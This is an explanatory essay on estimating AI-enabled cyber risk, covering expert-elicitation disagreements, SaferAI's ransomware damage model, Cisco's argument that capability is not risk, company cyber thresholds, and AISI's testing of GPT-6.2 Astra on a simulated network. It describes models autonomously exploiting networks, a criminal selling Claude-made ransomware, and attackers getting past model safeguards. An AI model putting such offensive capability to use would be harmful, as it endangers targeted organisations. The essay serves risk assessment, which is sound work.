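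For the hardest task, the average is (70 + 70 + 75 + 38 + 38) ÷ 5 = 58.2%, but none of the five experts gave an answer within 11 points of it. Group A thought such a model would raise the criminals' chance of success from 25% to about 72%, while group B thought it would raise it to 38%. A standard 95% range for the average runs from 35% to 81%. That range is too narrow because it treats the experts as independent, but they had talked to each other, and their answers are closer to two opinions than five.

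The experts almost agreed about a weak model but disagreed widely about a strong one. This is a problem because today's leading models are almost certainly at the strong end of this scale or beyond it.

The researchers recorded why the groups disagreed. Group A thought that many criminal groups have limited technical ability, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a great deal. Group B thought that real malware development is messier than a capture-the-flag task, and that few people know how to use a model well. RAND's 2026 retest has weakened group B's point about using models, because an ordinary coding agent needed little guidance. The point about messiness has held up better, since some models have scored well on individual tasks and still failed in cyber ranges.

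### From one step to a yearly loss

In December 2025, SaferAI and its co-authors extended the method to whole attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine combinations of attacker, target and method, from an amateur's phishing to espionage by a leading state. They took the attackers from RAND's five levels of operation. For each combination they estimated:

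expected yearly damage = attackers × attacks per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

One combination is a criminal group of about ten people that holds small and medium-sized companies to ransom. The study assumes that without AI there are 10 such groups, each making 200 attacks a year, and that each attack has a 6.4% chance of success and does about $0.8 million of damage if it succeeds. Multiplying these gives 128 successful attacks and about $102 million of damage a year.

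The damage figure is the sum of $650,000 in recovery costs and $165,000 in ransom, which is the average payment of about $550,000 multiplied by the share of victims who pay, about 30%. Both parts are uncertain, so even before the effect of AI is estimated, the yearly total ranges from $45 million, if both are at the low end of the study's ranges, to $243 million, if both are at the high end.

The disagreement in the earlier study would make the total much more uncertain. Suppose that one step of this attack had a 25% chance of success without AI, and that the experts disagreed about it as they did about malware. All the factors multiply, so if nothing else changed, group B's estimate would raise the yearly damage to $156 million and group A's to $294 million. That difference of almost $140 million comes from one step, and a real estimate has to cover several steps as well as the number of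 attackers, their attacks and the damage.

For this ransomware case, nine human experts estimated how AI would change each factor. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert argued that a better model doesn't remove the main barrier to joining a ransomware operation, which is getting accepted by the criminals who run it. One well-known gang, for example, required a deposit of one bitcoin.

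For the other eight cases, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary experts. On the ransomware case, the human experts estimated a much larger increase in total risk than the model did, in places more than ten times as large. The results for the other eight cases are therefore hard to rely on. This includes the most relevant result here, that Murray and colleagues did not find that AI consistently helped weak attackers more than strong ones. The AI of the time increased risk most in amateur phishing. AI appeared to reduce the damage from state espionage, but the researchers think this was partly because of how the simulated experts narrowed the ranges of uncertainty.

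Linking test scores to the estimates is also a problem, because the experts had to imagine a model that can solve every task up to a certain difficulty, and real models don't behave like that. On BountyBench, a public set of real software vulnerabilities, the best model available had found five. The researchers had ranked the tasks from easiest to hardest, and these five were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. To fit this result into their scale, they added up the ranks to get 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the model as if it could solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. This hides the easy tasks it failed and the much harder ones it solved.

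The study also leaves out improvements in defence and assumes that attackers can get past a model's safeguards. It advises against using the exact figures for decisions. The method is more useful for finding out what people disagree about. Unlike the phrase "expert level", it lets a critic who thinks 200 attacks a year is too high change that number and see how much the total falls.

### The argument that capability is not risk

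In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025), Lukošiūtė and Swanda of Cisco argue that the usual tests leave out most of what determines risk. A risk assessment has to identify what could go wrong and estimate how often it is likely to happen and how bad it would be. A test of a model's ability identifies a possible misuse and helps estimate how often it will happen, because attackers are more likely to use a tool that works.

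Whether attackers use it also depends on whether it cuts their costs, lets them attack more targets, is easy to use and helps them avoid detection. The harm depends on who adopts it, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible and whether it enables attacks by people who couldn't carry them out before.

Their main example is phishing. Studies had shown that language models write convincing phishing emails, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group saw a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service that offered free web addresses. Scammers had probably not been limited by their ability to write the emails. Researchers may even have tested the wrong skill, since the security researcher Cormac Herley has argued that scammers write implausible emails on purpose,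 so that only the most gullible people reply.

The phishing figures are weaker evidence than they look. They count reported attacks, so they would not rise if phishing emails became more convincing but no more numerous. They also cover only the first two years or so, when many criminals may not yet have adopted the tools.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tried their approach on chat assistants. They wrote 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask during an attack without revealing any bad intent. Three leading models of 2024 answered at least 90% of them, and between 33% and 55% of the answers were correct. Despite the high compliance rate, the researchers judged the risk moderate, because the assistants sped up known techniques but didn't let complete novices carry out whole attacks.

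This judgement was reasonable at the time but was soon out of date. Within months, a criminal who apparently couldn't write working malware without help was selling ransomware made with Claude. Adoption and impact can change as quickly as capability, so an assessment that includes them also needs frequent updates.

Nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will adopt, so broad tests of capability can serve as an early warning. This is the best reply to the paper's argument, and the paper itself includes it. AISI's tiers have worked fairly well as such a warning. Success on apprentice tasks rose several-fold between early 2024 and late 2025, and most of the known cases of AI doing a large part of an intrusion date from the second half of 2025 or later. The scores didn't show who would attack or whom, but a reader who took the rise seriously would have had some time to prepare.

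### Why a simple skill scale is still useful

A simple scale is also cheap, since AISI can run a model through a whole set of tasks for a few thousand dollars. In SaferAI's ransomware case, each expert had to give 50 estimates with reasons and then revise them, which took weeks or months of part-time work. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. A government institute that gets a new model briefly before release can't repeat that process for every model.

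It is also more repeatable. If two teams run the same model on the same tasks with the same budget and scaffold, their scores should differ only by chance. Two panels of experts can differ by a factor of two, as SaferAI's groups did.

Scores can also stay comparable over years if AISI keeps the tasks and the budget fixed. Estimates of yearly damage are harder to compare, because crime changes too. Murray and colleagues give the example of a ransomware gang that used to both steal and encrypt victims' files, but now increasingly just steals them. Ransom payments also fluctuate, so the estimated risk could double from one year to the next even if the AI models didn't change.

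The other methods all depend on capability tests. The DeepMind researchers used them to judge which stages of an attack a model makes easier, and SaferAI used them to tell its experts what a model could do. A skill scale is a sensible way to record that information. The other methods help work out what a score implies about attackers, which AISI leaves to its readers.

### How AI companies word their thresholds

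AI companies have to take a similar step when they decide which precautions a model needs. Their safety policies require stronger protection for models that cross set thresholds. Companies revise these policies often, so the table gives the date of each wording.

| Policy | Threshold | What the model can do | What the wording refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Cyber enablement level 1 | Enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks | Attacker's skill, and effects |
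| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Cyber uplift level 1 | Help significantly with high-impact attacks and make them at least ten times cheaper | Cost, and effects |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Effects |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High | Remove bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Operations and targets |
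| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Operations and targets |
| Anthropic, 2025 | None, but an ability to monitor | Greatly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | Type of attack |

Only DeepMind's 2024 wording depends on the attacker's skill. To show that a model enables an amateur, a company would need an uplift study with amateurs, or at least a test in which the model carries out the whole attack, rather than just an expert-tier score.

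The other wordings need different evidence. The tenfold cost reduction is close to what the DeepMind researchers tried to measure, and by their figures an attacker would need free help with the five most expensive stages to reach it. Showing expected harm on a severe scale requires a calculation like SaferAI's, with the same disagreements. OpenAI's thresholds are easier to test because they describe what a model does to a target, although "reasonably hardened" leaves a lot of room for judgement.

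Murray and colleagues object to capability thresholds in general, because a company that measures only whether a model has crossed one doesn't know how much risk the model adds, and so can't show that its precautions reduce the risk enough. They are right about what thresholds can't prove, but a company that waited for experts to agree on a damage figure might never act, and a threshold at least commits it to doing something.

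### What AISI's support for a "Critical" rating meant

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cyber capability when it launched the model in November 2026. According to Constantin, AISI said on 1 December that its results on the Zero Energy range supported OpenAI's view that both this model and GPT-6 Astra met the threshold. "Critical" is a level on OpenAI's scale, not a fifth AISI tier above "expert", and it doesn't mean that the models are equivalent to a state agency.

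Under OpenAI's April 2025 wording, a model can be Critical in two ways, and Zero Energy is evidence for only one of them, which is devising and carrying out a new attack on a hardened target from a general goal. According to the summary of the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range tests whether models can find and exploit a route through a company network by themselves when nobody has planted one. That is close to what OpenAI describes, especially as the models invented some of their techniques.

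The match isn't perfect, because the models started with a machine on the network and faced no human defenders. The range was also one simulated network, so it provides no direct evidence about the other way to qualify, which involves unknown flaws in many real critical systems. It is therefore fair to say that the results support the conclusion, but not that they prove it.

The rating also describes the model without its safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the test therefore doesn't show that someone with the public version could break into a real company. Under the April 2025 policy, a model rated High needs safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical also needs them during development. So OpenAI could rate a model Critical and still release it if it judged the safeguards good enough.

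How well the rating reflects what attackers can do depends on who can use the model without those safeguards. At present, attackers need either stolen access to an unprotected version or a reliable way around the safeguards. Once open-weight models catch up, anyone with enough computing power could run a comparable model without safeguards.
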